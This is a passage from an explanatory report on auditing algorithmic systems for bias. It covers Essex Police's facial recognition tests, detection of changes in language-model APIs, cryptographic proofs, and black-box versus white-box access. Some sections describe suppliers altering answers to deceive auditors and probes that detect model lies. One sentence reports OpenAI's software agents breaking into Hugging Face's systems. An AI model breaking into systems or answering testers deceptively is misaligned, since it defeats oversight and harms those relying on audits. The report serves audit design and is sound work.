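At every threshold in the table that produced any alerts, including 55, Black women's false alert rate was four to seven times the overall rate, and no white woman had a false alert. When NPL lowered the threshold from 55 to 50, the number of people with false alerts rose from three to ten, the difference became significant and the verdict changed. The results at 55 are therefore better evidence of too little data than of equal treatment.

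NPL could have supported its verdict better by using its third condition. Essex Police's watchlists average about 2,000 people, a ninetieth of the number of photographs in the test. One of the 60 women had false alerts, and the exact 95% interval for that share runs up to about 9%. Even if 9% of Black women set off a false alert on half their walks when compared with all the test photographs, the expected rate would be about 0.5 per 1,000 with a watchlist of 2,000, which is within the national guidance. With a watchlist of 18,000, it would be 4.5 per 1,000. The data therefore support a pass for the lists Essex uses, but not for the larger ones that NPL also passed.

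The same problem affects the share of wanted people whom the software finds. At 55, it found 94.3% of Black men and 86.5% of white men. NPL compared all six groups together and got a *p*-value of 0.15, so differences at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. But a joint test can hide one large gap among several small ones. The gap between Black and white men is 7.8 points, with a standard error of 2.5 points based on NPL's standard errors for the two groups (1.4 and 2.1 points). At 3.1 times its standard error, the gap is just large enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 15 pairs of groups.

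Some of that gap may come from differences between the test days. The software found 93% of people at Piccadilly Circus on 28 July 2022 and 84% in Oxford Street on 7 July. More of the Black volunteers came on 28 July than on the other dates. NPL could separate the effect of the day from that of race by comparing Black and white volunteers who walked on the same day.

A gap of the same size can also be significant at one threshold but not at another. At a threshold of 55, the software found 90.8% of Black people and 87.6% of white people, a gap of 3.2 points, and NPL classed the variation between ethnic groups as not significant. At 40, it found 97.4% and 94.2%, the same gap, but the variation was significant. The results at 40 were less scattered, so the test could detect a smaller difference.

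### What zero errors among 60 women can rule out

At a threshold of 0.9, Cognitec's software produced no false positives among the 60 Black women. By the rule of three, up to 5% of Black women could still be prone to false positives. If the tester counted the roughly 590 photographs instead of the 60 women, this upper limit would appear to be 0.5%.

The tester has to count people rather than photographs, as with repeat claimants in the fraud test, because a woman who closely resembles somebody in the database will probably match that person again in her next photograph. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 Black women are wrongly matched, a laboratory would need to test about 3,000 Black women and find no errors.

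If 5% of Black women were prone to false positives, and the software wrongly matched half of each of these women's photographs, the false positive rate for Black women would be 2.5%. NPL could still have found no false positives among the Black women it tested.

The false positive rate also depends on the size of the database. A system tested on 180,000 photographs would produce fewer false positives with a small watchlist, because there are far fewer faces to confuse anyone with, and more with the Police National Database, which holds millions of photographs. Cognitec's overall false positive rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 18% with 100 times as many photographs, if they were otherwise similar.

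### Half as many found in the street

University of Cambridge researchers also tested Corsight's software for Essex Police in February 2025. They had 188 actors walk past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, Biometric Update reports, compared with 89% in NPL's test.

| | NPL | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Corsight Apollo 4 | Corsight, as installed in Essex's vans |
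| Walks recorded | July and August 2022, London and Cardiff | February 2025, Chelmsford |
| Method | Replay of stored video | Live cameras |
| People | 401 | 188 |
| Threshold | 55 | 55 |
| Watchlist subjects found | 89% | 51% |
| Black people found, compared with white people | 3 points more, not significant | About 10 points more, significant |

Both studies used the same threshold but may have tested different versions of the software, which could explain some of the gap between their results. Essex Police describe both studies as tests of the algorithm they use, but Jennings names a version only for the NPL study. The supplier also revised the algorithm after the Cambridge results, and the force gives no date for the change.

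The test conditions probably explain more. NPL's volunteers walked on bright summer days. NPL asked them not to bunch together or look down at their phones, and took their watchlist photographs the same day with a good camera. A van in February has less light and its own cameras, lenses and mounting height. The Alan Turing Institute notes that a live system may also limit how many faces or video frames it processes to keep up. None of these explanations is proven. NPL's results varied only between 84% and 93% over five days, so ordinary changes in weather and location are unlikely to account for a fall to 51%.

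Corsight's software scored higher still in a 2022 test by the US Department of Homeland Security, where it identified 99.8% of people overall and more than 99.3% in every skin tone group, according to Jennings. A buyer who saw only that result would expect the system to miss one wanted person in 500, but in Chelmsford it missed one in two.

The two British studies' findings on bias are closer than their conclusions suggest. Both found that the software recognised Black people more often than white people. NPL's gap of 3.2 points has a standard error of about 2.1, so its 95% interval extends above 7 points, which is not far below Cambridge's estimate. Harder conditions may also widen the gap, because the groups can't differ much when a system finds nearly everyone.

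Being recognised more often is not an error, and it benefits a missing child. But a wanted Black person who walks past the cameras is more likely to be stopped than a wanted white person. Matt Bland, a criminologist and one of the Cambridge researchers, thought this needed further investigation.

The Cambridge study also found that false alerts were very rare, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the participants. The researchers thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone" (quoted in Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). If each misidentified person had a one in four chance of being Black, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. This suggests a racial difference in error rates, but six people are too few to estimate the size of any difference.

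### The pause in Essex

Essex Police used live face recognition from August 2024, always at a threshold of 55. They paused its use on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. The public learned of the pause in March 2026 from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

The force has given two reasons for the pause. Jennings links it first to the three false alerts and later to the Cambridge findings. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, a response to both studies, gives only the Cambridge findings as a reason. It says the force waited for NPL's results, asked the supplier to reduce the disparity and consulted the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor.

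Cambridge had suggested a threshold below 55, which would find more people. Taylor advised against going above 55, because the system would miss dangerous offenders, and against going below 50 without an exceptional need. A threshold of 51 would find 1.7% more people, but he thought this was not necessarily worth 0.23% more false alarms.

The second figure appears to come from NPL's results for 180,000 photographs. With Essex's typical watchlist of 2,000, the increase would be about 90 times smaller, or one extra false alert for every 39,000 people who pass. That makes the case for a lower threshold stronger than the advice suggests. But NPL found significant differences in false alerts between groups at a threshold of 50, so the force would make more arrests at the expense of some protection for Black women.

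Essex Police also say that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. This claim is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge researchers' comment on the four Black people out of six. The claim is accurate for NPL's study at 55, but only because three people with false alerts were too few to provide such evidence.

In their April 2026 procedure, Essex Police (2026) attribute the three false alerts in August to poor watchlist images rather than to an error in the algorithm, and describe a new minimum size for faces. Jennings's details support this explanation for the first alert, which came from a tiny image that the system should have rejected. The third alert scored 75 and came from a file well above the recommended size, though the image showed the face in profile. No false alert in NPL's test scored above 61, so a threshold that produced no errors among 401 volunteers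 would not have prevented this one.

The force's ethics advisers, the Data Ethics Committee (2025), sensibly recommended that Essex Police bring NPL and Cambridge together to work out why their results differed. A joint test could settle much of the disagreement by recording new video of people walking past the Essex vans and running it through both versions of the software.

Live recognition resumed in April 2026. According to a company announcement covered in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, by summer the system had scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments and produced 173 alerts, none of them false. If the faces were independent, that would put the false alert rate below about 1 in 118,000, which is lower than NPL's estimate for a watchlist of similar size.

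Such counts depend on accurate records, and the published totals for Essex Police's 76 deployments before the restart disagree. On their website, Essex Police report four false alerts among "more than 108,000" faces, while Jennings gives 2,586,230 faces. The first total implies about one false alert per 27,000 faces, and the second implies about one per 650,000. The larger total is more plausible, because a single deployment in October 2024 scanned 39,401 faces.

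Deployment records also cannot show how many wanted people the system misses, because nobody knows how many walked past unnoticed. The force would have to send actors past the cameras again to find out whether the system still misses half of them and whether it still finds Black people more often.

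## Is the system that was tested the one people get?

A test result applies to one version of a system with one set of settings. NPL's findings on Cognitec's and Corsight's software, for example, hold only for the versions and thresholds it tested. Even a well-run test may not describe the system people get, because the supplier may update the model, the customer may run it with different settings, or the supplier may answer a tester differently from ordinary users.

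Language models are updated often. Customers usually reach them through an endpoint, an internet address that takes in text and returns the model's answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have a 58% chance of changing at least once within a year. No provider the researchers contacted confirmed a particular change, but one, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

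Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts how infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded its Claude models' answers for weeks before anyone noticed, affecting 16% of requests to one model at their peak. If the fraud program's supplier rents its language model from another company, even the supplier may not know when the model changes.

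Settings are easier to control, because the agency usually chooses them. If a manager lowers the fraud program's threshold, the laboratory's result no longer applies. The report should therefore list every setting, and the agency should log any changes.

### What one audit can promise about later versions

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, January 2026) works out when an audit of one model can also cover its replacements. It concentrates on the demographic parity gap, which for the fraud program is the difference between the two groups in the share of claims flagged.

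The supplier must first declare what kinds of model it may switch to. The auditor collects the current model's answers on a random sample of cases and estimates the gap. It then searches the declared set for models that satisfy

|gap(new model) − gap(tested model)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small margin. These models form what Ajarra and Basu call the prospect class. A switch to any of them preserves the gap to within ε. In a "weak" audit the auditor only has to find one such model, and in a "strong" audit it has to find them all.

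The number of samples needed depends on how many possible updates the supplier wants to be able to choose from. For a weak audit with *K* declared models and an accepted chance of error δ, the number grows at most in proportion to log(8*K*/δ)/ε². With δ at 5%, going from 100 declared models to 10,000 increases the sample by just under half, while halving ε quadruples it.

Most kinds of model include infinitely many possible models, so the auditor cannot count them. Ajarra and Basu measure how many different patterns of group treatment the models can produce, which they call the SP dimension (for statistical parity). A program can flag or pass two people from group A and one from group B in eight ways, but these produce only five possible gaps between the groups' flag rates: −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100 percentage points. An auditor who cares only about the gap therefore has fewer possibilities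 to tell apart than someone trying to reconstruct the model. The necessary sample grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension divided by ε², and if the dimension is infinite, no sample is large enough.

If the supplier can make any update, a single audit covers only the version tested. If the supplier declares a limited set of updates and keeps to it, the audit can also identify which of them would have about the same gap, as long as the claimants stay similar. Those updates may still differ from the tested version on other measures, such as accuracy. For example, if the tested program has no gap, a replacement that flags claims at random would have no gap either.

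Ajarra and Basu tried the method on the COMPAS data and on student performance data. They assumed the supplier would replace a simple statistical model with a neural network or a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), and sampled a limited number of models to represent each infinite set. With 1,000 samples, they estimated the share of models in the prospect class to within 0.5 percentage points. Their estimate of the gap itself was off by 2.3 points on COMPAS and 0.8 on the student data, which seems to contradict their statement that the error stayed below their 0.5-point margin.

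A simpler option is for an agency to have the laboratory keep its test claims and run each new version on them. The investigators' findings, which are the expensive part, are already paid for. The laboratory should still replace some of the claims each time so that the supplier cannot tune its product to them.

### Fixing the version with a fingerprint

The agency needs to know when the software has changed to tell whether a retest is due. It can detect changes with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same string.

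1. The laboratory calculates the fingerprint of the software package it is about to test. It does not need to be able to read the model inside.
2. It prints the fingerprint in its report, next to the result.
3. The agency calculates the fingerprint of its installed copy before first use and at intervals afterwards, and compares the two.

This takes almost no effort, but the fingerprint has to cover everything that affects the answers. The fingerprint in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) covers the model's weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each word. For the fraud program, the fingerprint should also cover the threshold.

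The method assumes that the agency has a copy of the software. If it runs on the supplier's servers instead, the agency can see a published fingerprint of the model but cannot tell whether the answers come from that model.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof can supply that evidence without revealing the model. The supplier publishes a fingerprint of the weights. For each answer, it writes the model's calculation as a long list of equations and produces a proof that they all hold for those weights, that input and that output. The laboratory then checks the proof against the fingerprint. *NanoZK* (2026) describes such a system, meant partly for third-party auditors, who must verify every layer of the model to get the full guarantee.

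A proof takes much longer to produce than to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports tests in which an established system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion weights, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. At that speed, proving one run for each of the 2,500 honest claims in the laboratory's second test would take 11 days on one machine. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the proving time for a model with 13 billion weights at close to 15 minutes per run.

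The agency could ask for proofs of a random sample of live answers instead, as long as the supplier hands over the answers before it learns which ones the agency picked. If 5% of answers came from another model, a random sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. At 388 seconds per proof, 100 proofs would take about 11 hours.

Researchers have also reduced the computation needed for proofs by checking only part of each calculation. The lighter method in *Towards Verifiable AI* prepares its proof in milliseconds, but the proof is about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. Song checks randomly chosen pieces, and the default settings are meant to catch a deviation only when it affects at least half of the calculation or half of the words. Lowering that threshold to a tenth makes the proof require about 6.6 times the resources. Song's design has the advantage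 of checking the model as customers use it. Earlier systems produce proofs for a version that uses whole-number arithmetic, which can give different answers.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to a sign-off. According to Xia and colleagues, its certificate shows that a model with a given fingerprint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. Producing a certificate took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and checking it took under half a second. Those times are for a single short run, so a full test would take far longer.

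Xia and colleagues also describe two faster alternatives. Special hardware can confirm which software is running on it, but the customer must trust the chip's maker. Several providers can run the same model and compare answers, which works if at least one of them is honest.

### Hiding the test cases in a larger set

Proofs require a lot of computing from the supplier. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a safeguard that requires less computing, in which the supplier knows a test is taking place but not which cases count.

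1. The laboratory and the supplier agree on a large set of cases.
2. The supplier runs its system on all of them and fixes the answers with a fingerprint, so it cannot change them later.
3. The laboratory picks its test cases at random from the set. It fetches their answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets someone read an entry in a database without the database's owner learning which entry it was.
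4. The laboratory calculates the gap from those answers.

The laboratory also includes some control cases, for which it already knows the answer that ordinary users get. If the supplier has altered a share *f* of its answers, the chance that at least one of *k* control cases reveals it is

1 − (1 − *q* × *f*)ᵏ,

where *q* is the chance that the supplier does not recognise a control case. With 50 control cases, *q* at 0.8 and 5% of answers altered, the chance is 87%.

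Godinot and colleagues applied this formula to three datasets, assuming the supplier wanted to hide half of its demographic parity gap. The laboratory tested half of the agreed cases and had up to 50 control cases.

| Data and groups compared | Real gap (points) | Detection, ordinary test | Detection, hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 | 44% | 68% |
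| Credit card defaults, gender | 2.8 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit card defaults, education | 4.4 | 15% | 27% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.8 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The table uses 50 control cases. The hate-speech result is so poor because the gap is small and the smaller group makes up only 8% of the cases.

Hiding the test cases nearly doubles most of these rates, but the rates are calculated, and no supplier was caught. They also depend on the supplier concealing its whole gap in the hidden test, to be safe, and only half of it in the ordinary one. A supplier willing to take a bigger risk of failing would alter fewer answers, so the real advantage of hiding the cases may be smaller.

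The method needs only modest computing power. Fetching an answer from a 128-megabyte database took 28 milliseconds, and the supplier had to process twice as many cases as the laboratory tested. Investigators need to examine only the cases that count. But someone must have the power to make the supplier take part, and the agreed set must resemble the cases the system handles in real use. Because the supplier knows the whole set, only the control cases connect its answers to those that ordinary users get. Control cases are also less useful for language models that sometimes give different answers to the same question.

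### Pooling results from several auditors

Another approach is to test with cases from organisations that already use the system. One hospital or employer rarely has enough cases for a good test, and privacy law may stop it from sharing them. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method called Auditopus, which pools counts instead of cases.

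In each round, every auditor submits some of its own cases to the system. It then shares four numbers: how many cases came from each group (*A* and *B*) and how many of those got a positive answer (*a* and *b*). The pooled gap is

Σ*a*/Σ*A* − Σ*b*/Σ*B*.

Averaging the auditors' separate gaps could give a very different answer from pooling their data. Suppose one office's program flags 9 of 90 people from group A and 1 of 10 from group B, and a second office's program flags 5 of 10 from group A and 45 of 90 from group B. Neither office has a gap, so the average gap is zero, but the pooled rates are 14% for group A and 46% for group B.

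A dishonest auditor could send false counts, so the other auditors compare each report with that auditor's earlier ones. An honest auditor draws from a fixed collection of cases, so its rates should vary only by chance. A report *S* standard deviations from the auditor's past rates gets a weight of 1/(1 + *S*)², which is a quarter at one standard deviation and about 1% at the maximum of eight.

Biswas and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies. They chose three comparisons between men and women, with real gaps of 27.2, 14.8 and 6.3 points, and set a tolerance of five points. Twenty honest auditors and between one and 19 dishonest ones each submitted 300 cases per round.

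| Method of combining reports | Wrongly declared fair | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 97% | 15.8 |
| Trimmed mean, which drops the extremes | 41% | 9.0 |
| Median | 24% | 13.5 |
| Auditopus | 3% | 3.4 |

All the wrong verdicts under Auditopus concerned the 6.3-point gap, which is close to the tolerance. Every comparison in the experiments had a gap above the tolerance, so the results don't show how often the method would call a fair system unfair.

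The method assumes that somebody has vetted the auditors and that dishonest ones do not work together. It also assumes that the supplier answers auditors' queries like any others, since they look like ordinary use. It therefore protects against dishonest auditors, unlike the hidden test, which protects against a dishonest supplier. For the fraud program, several benefits agencies could pool their counts of flagged claims, but they would also need investigators' findings to compare false positive rates.

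### Unannounced repeat tests

A laboratory can also buy access as an ordinary customer and repeat a small test without notice. Full tests are expensive to repeat, so Chauvin and colleagues designed cheap tests that detect only whether the system has changed.

The method from 2026 uses prompts for which a model is almost evenly split between two first words. Even a small change to the model usually makes one of the words much more likely than the other. To find such prompts, the tester sends short random ones three times each, with the model's randomness at its lowest setting, and keeps those that get different answers. The tester then sends five of them 50 times each to set a reference, and three times each at every later check.

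Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched a public notice that the provider had replaced the model with an entirely different one. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. The 2025 method costs less, about $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, but it needs the probabilities the model assigns to its words, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach supplied them.

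Neither method shows what changed or whether the change matters for fairness, so an alarm is a reason to run the full test again. The laboratory could check the fraud program in a similar way by resubmitting claims that scored just above or below 50, because their flags are the most likely to change.

### How long should a sign-off last?

A fixed expiry date is simple, and it forces a retest even if only the claimants have changed and not the software, a change no fingerprint can detect. But if a sign-off lasts a year, people could use an untested version for most of that year.

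Retesting after every change closes that gap, but it may make small repairs so expensive that suppliers put them off. Continuous monitoring can catch problems between tests. The agency can compare the share of claims flagged in each group every month without new investigations, though a rise might mean more fraud rather than a worse program. Like comparisons of many groups, monthly checks need a stricter significance level than a single test.

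These methods work best together. The agency could tie the sign-off to a fingerprint, require a retest when the fingerprint changes, set an expiry date to deal with changes in the claimants, and bring the date forward if monitoring finds a problem. It would still need a rule for which changes are too small to require the full test.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a rule for medical software. Manufacturers must generally apply again when a change could significantly alter a device's safety and effectiveness, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. For AI software, the original application can include a plan for future changes. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will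 develop, validate and introduce them, and their effects. Changes covered by the plan need no new application, but the guidance also explains when one is still required, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

Like Ajarra and Basu's theory, this approach depends on the supplier declaring its updates in advance. The manufacturer does the validation described in the plan, so each update gets a first-party test under a method the regulator has reviewed. A benefits agency that wanted third-party evidence for every version could accept the same kind of plan and have the laboratory run the tests.

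## What can black-box testing not show, and what does more access add?

If two programs give the same answer to every possible input, a black-box test cannot tell them apart, even if one supplier tried to be fair and the other set out to discriminate. This limit is logical, so no amount of testing can overcome it. Other limits are practical, and a larger or better-designed test would reduce them.

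### Limits of cost and limits of logic

A form with 40 yes-or-no boxes can be filled in about 1.1 trillion ways, and trying them all at 1,000 queries a second would take 35 years. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. One such assumption is that the laboratory drew its test claims at random from the agency's files. If it did, the measured error rate also applies, within its uncertainty, to similar untested claims. That rate doesn't show how the program would treat one particular odd claim, and the sample will probably miss a failure that affects one claim in a million.

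Dividing a sample into combinations of groups also leaves few cases in each. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups, birth at home or abroad, and disability or none make 240 combinations, so the 950 honest claims in the first fraud test would provide about four for each. The agency could pay for more claims, but neither that nor full access to the model would let it compare groups that nobody has recorded. If its files don't show who is dyslexic, the laboratory could easily miss that the revised program misreads dyslexic people's letters.

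Black-box testing can't show what caused a disparity, however many tests are run. By changing one input at a time, a tester can learn that the program flags more claims from a certain district. But the program's outputs can't show whether the supplier wrote that rule on purpose or the model learned it from old records, because both could lead to exactly the same program.

Correct answers also don't show whether the test cases were in a program's training data. Suppose 30% of the test claims were, and the program gets all of those right but only 85% of new ones. Its measured accuracy would be 89.5%, but its accuracy on the agency's new claims would be 85%. The laboratory can avoid this error without access to the training data by testing on claims made after training ended.

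Neither black-box testing nor fuller access to the software can show what people do with its answers. The revised fraud program wrongly flags 6% of honest claimants born in the country and 9% of those born abroad. If caseworkers notice and drop half of the wrong flags in the first group but only a quarter in the second, the gap grows from 3.0 percentage points to about 3.8. The laboratory would have to study the caseworkers to find this out.

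### Five objections to black-box audits, and a reply

Casper and colleagues list five shortcomings of black-box access. Cathy O'Neil, whose company does black-box audits, responded on her blog, mathbabe, in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She calls all five wrong, though she accepts that three are true and denies only that they are flaws in an audit.

The first objection is that testers cannot understand a system in general from its answers, so they have to guess which inputs matter. O'Neil replies that she uses all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated actual people, so she doesn't have to guess. For average error rates she is right, since past cases are a better guide than invented ones. Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as those caused by inputs designed to fool the system. These failures matter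 less for fairness between groups, but they do matter for the accuracy of a fraud-detection program, because fraudsters will look for claims it misses.

Casper and colleagues also object that a black-box tester cannot study a system's components separately. O'Neil agrees, and says an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where. That aim suits a sign-off test, because claimants deal with the system as a whole.

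The third objection, that black-box results can mislead, is the most serious one for bias. A system might pass simple tests for discrimination and still have biased reasoning. O'Neil doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a battery of tests. But a system can pass because of who happens to be in the sample. Suppose a program wrongly flags 20% of honest claimants in one district and 10% elsewhere, and 40% of group A and 40% of group B live in that district. Both groups have a false positive rate of 14%. If the share of group B living there rises to 70%, its rate becomes 17%, although the program hasn't changed. Repeat tests would catch this after the harm had begun, whereas a tester who knew about the district rule could have warned the agency beforehand.

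Casper and colleagues add that suppliers who know the test can adjust their answers to it. O'Neil's reply does not address this.

The two sides agree on the fourth point, that black-box methods of explaining a system's decisions are unreliable. O'Neil thinks explanations of algorithms are nearly always nonsense and would rather test for harm. A laboratory can measure error rates without explaining the system's decisions, but a claimant who wants to contest a flag needs to know the reason for it, which an error rate doesn't provide.

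The last objection is that black-box results give little help in fixing a fault. O'Neil regards repair as an engineer's job, and sees a conflict of interest if the auditor does it too, because the auditor would gain by finding problems to fix. The ISO/IEC definition of a third party supports her, since a laboratory that redesigned the fraud program could hardly test it impartially afterwards.

On the narrow question of whether a system meets a stated limit on errors or group differences, O'Neil has the stronger case on most points. But her audits use more than black-box access. Companies hand over their historical data, either voluntarily or because regulators require it, and Casper and colleagues would count such deployment records as outside-the-box access. Without these records, a tester would have to choose inputs by judgment.

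### Audits as hypothesis tests

Cen and Alur approach the question from the requirement. They write it as a function *g* of the system *f*, which complies if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. For a five-point limit on the demographic parity gap,

*g*(*f*) = |flag rate for group A − flag rate for group B| − 5 points.

A gap of three points gives *g*(*f*) = −2, so the system complies. The function *g* depends only on the program's answers and on who the claimants are. The audit is therefore a hypothesis test, and the tester needs enough answers to decide whether *g*(*f*) ≤ 0 or *g*(*f*) > 0. If a requirement concerns something other than the answers, such as the supplier's intentions, the tester needs other evidence.

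Their longer paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explains why other kinds of access cannot replace access to the finished model. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the settings and the training method, so the data alone don't show how the model on sale behaves. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to both crash-testing it and inspecting its parts. The same black-box test works on products with different designs, and after the supplier changes a design.

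Cen and Alur concede that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions, which often matter in US law, or whether the developer followed good practice. They also accept that the tests may not show whether the system made a mistake in a particular person's case, and don't identify what the supplier needs to fix. They call black-box access "often sufficient" in one version of their argument and the minimum in the longer paper. Their position is therefore closer to that of Casper and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest.

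Their claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong, because a supplier can make the system respond differently to testers than to customers. They do list this kind of manipulation as an open problem, and Cen has since helped measure it.

### How much does access to the model add?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much extra access helps an audit. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out the audit in place of a human. They varied the probe's size, its number of queries and how much of the audited model it could access.

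For the first task, Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small classifiers with different demographic parity gaps and used the probe to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. Giving the probe the classifier's internal calculations as well as its answers reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Using more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points when the probe was reasonably large. They explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the answers, so the answers already contain the information needed to estimate it.

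A sign-off test uses thousands of cases, so internal access would probably add even less to its estimate of this gap. But the result doesn't cover gaps in error rates. To compare false positive rates, a tester must know which claims were honest, and internal access to the model doesn't provide that information.

In the second task, the supplier sometimes returned the model's answer to a different case, chosen to look plausible. With yes-or-no answers alone, the probe did no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.50), however many queries it had. Adding the model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and adding its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and answer) raised it by another 0.11, to about 0.69. That is still far too low to accuse a supplier over a single answer. A black-box tester can use control cases instead.

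The third task was to detect false statements by language models. With full access and the most data, probes had an average AUC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. An auditor who uses such a white-box detector should therefore first test it on failures unlike those in its training data.

Grey-box access can speed up a test, but not reliably. In the census audits by Pitsiorlas and colleagues, using logits sped up the test of demographic parity but typically left the test of true positive rates inconclusive.

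Suppliers can give deeper access without handing over the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting testers run their tools on the supplier's servers without copying the weights, or work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. On-site access can still be narrow. After OpenAI's software agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could investigate only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

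### Did the program use race, or a stand-in for it?

With enough queries, a paired test can show whether a system responds directly to a protected attribute such as race. It is harder to tell whether the system uses a stand-in for that attribute. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a bank that decides who gets a home loan. In the example, two zip codes are mostly white and two are mostly black.

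If a bank offers loans only in white zip codes, approval rates will differ by race and a black-box tester will see it. If it picks one white and one black zip code for reasons unrelated to race, the rates will be the same. But a bank can also hide discrimination by keeping the rates equal. Suppose it offers loans to people in the white zip codes who want to borrow, and to people in the black zip codes who don't. If half of each group wants to borrow, both groups have a 50% approval rate, yet hardly anyone in the black zip codes who wants a loan gets one.

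A good black-box tester could find this by comparing keen applicants separately, if they thought to do so. But the program's answers would still not show how it reached them. Datta and colleagues therefore search the program's code for an intermediate result that closely matches the protected attribute, so that each predicts the other, and that can change the program's final answer when it is changed. They prove that no definition of using such a result can meet a set of reasonable conditions if it considers only what a program computes and not how its code does so. When the search finds such a result, a person has to judge whether its use is acceptable, because a lender may have a legitimate business reason for it.

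Under a definition based on code, a supplier could rewrite a program to compute the same answers differently and perhaps get a different verdict. That is a drawback in a sign-off test of outcomes. The definition is more useful to a court deciding what caused a disparity, or to an engineer who has to remove it.

White-box access can also show whether a model still holds information about people's groups that its output scores no longer reveal. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025), an attacker guessing people's groups from a model's output scores was right 56.5% of the time. After the model was trained to be fairer, the attacker's success rate fell to 47.5%, close to random guessing. When the attacker used the model's internal features instead, the success rate was 83.4% before this training and 82.9% after it.

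The 82.9% doesn't prove discrimination, because a model can hold information without using it. The opposite finding would be more informative. Casper and colleagues reason that if nobody can read an attribute from a model's internals, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't treat people differently because of it than any set of example answers. The experiment also gives suppliers a fair reason to be cautious about granting such access, since a tester could use it to work out personal details that the answers don't reveal.

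### The health-care algorithm that predicted costs

In a well-known case from US health care, information from outside the model explained a disparity. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

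The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them. Suppose an illness costs $10,000 a year in one group and $6,000 in another that gets less treatment. An algorithm that predicted costs perfectly would give the second group lower scores for the same illness, and a test that used costs as the reference standard would find no errors.

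A tester with only the scores and the health records could have found the disparity. The tester might have guessed the cause after noticing that scores followed spending, but would have struggled to rule out other explanations without knowing the training target, which explained the disparity.

O'Neil mentions this algorithm, which she attributes to Optum, as an example of what audits are for, namely finding out that a system treats Black patients badly. That finding is reason enough for a hospital not to buy it. But Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm as typical of the industry's approach, so a hospital that knew only that this product had failed might well have bought another with the same fault. If it knows the cause, it can ask every supplier what its algorithm was trained to predict.

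### The records a tester needs

Sometimes a few counts of past decisions are enough to provide evidence of discrimination. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm that the tax authority used to detect fraud in childcare benefits. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) reports that the institute had only confusion matrices of past decisions for each group and could not query the model. Its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

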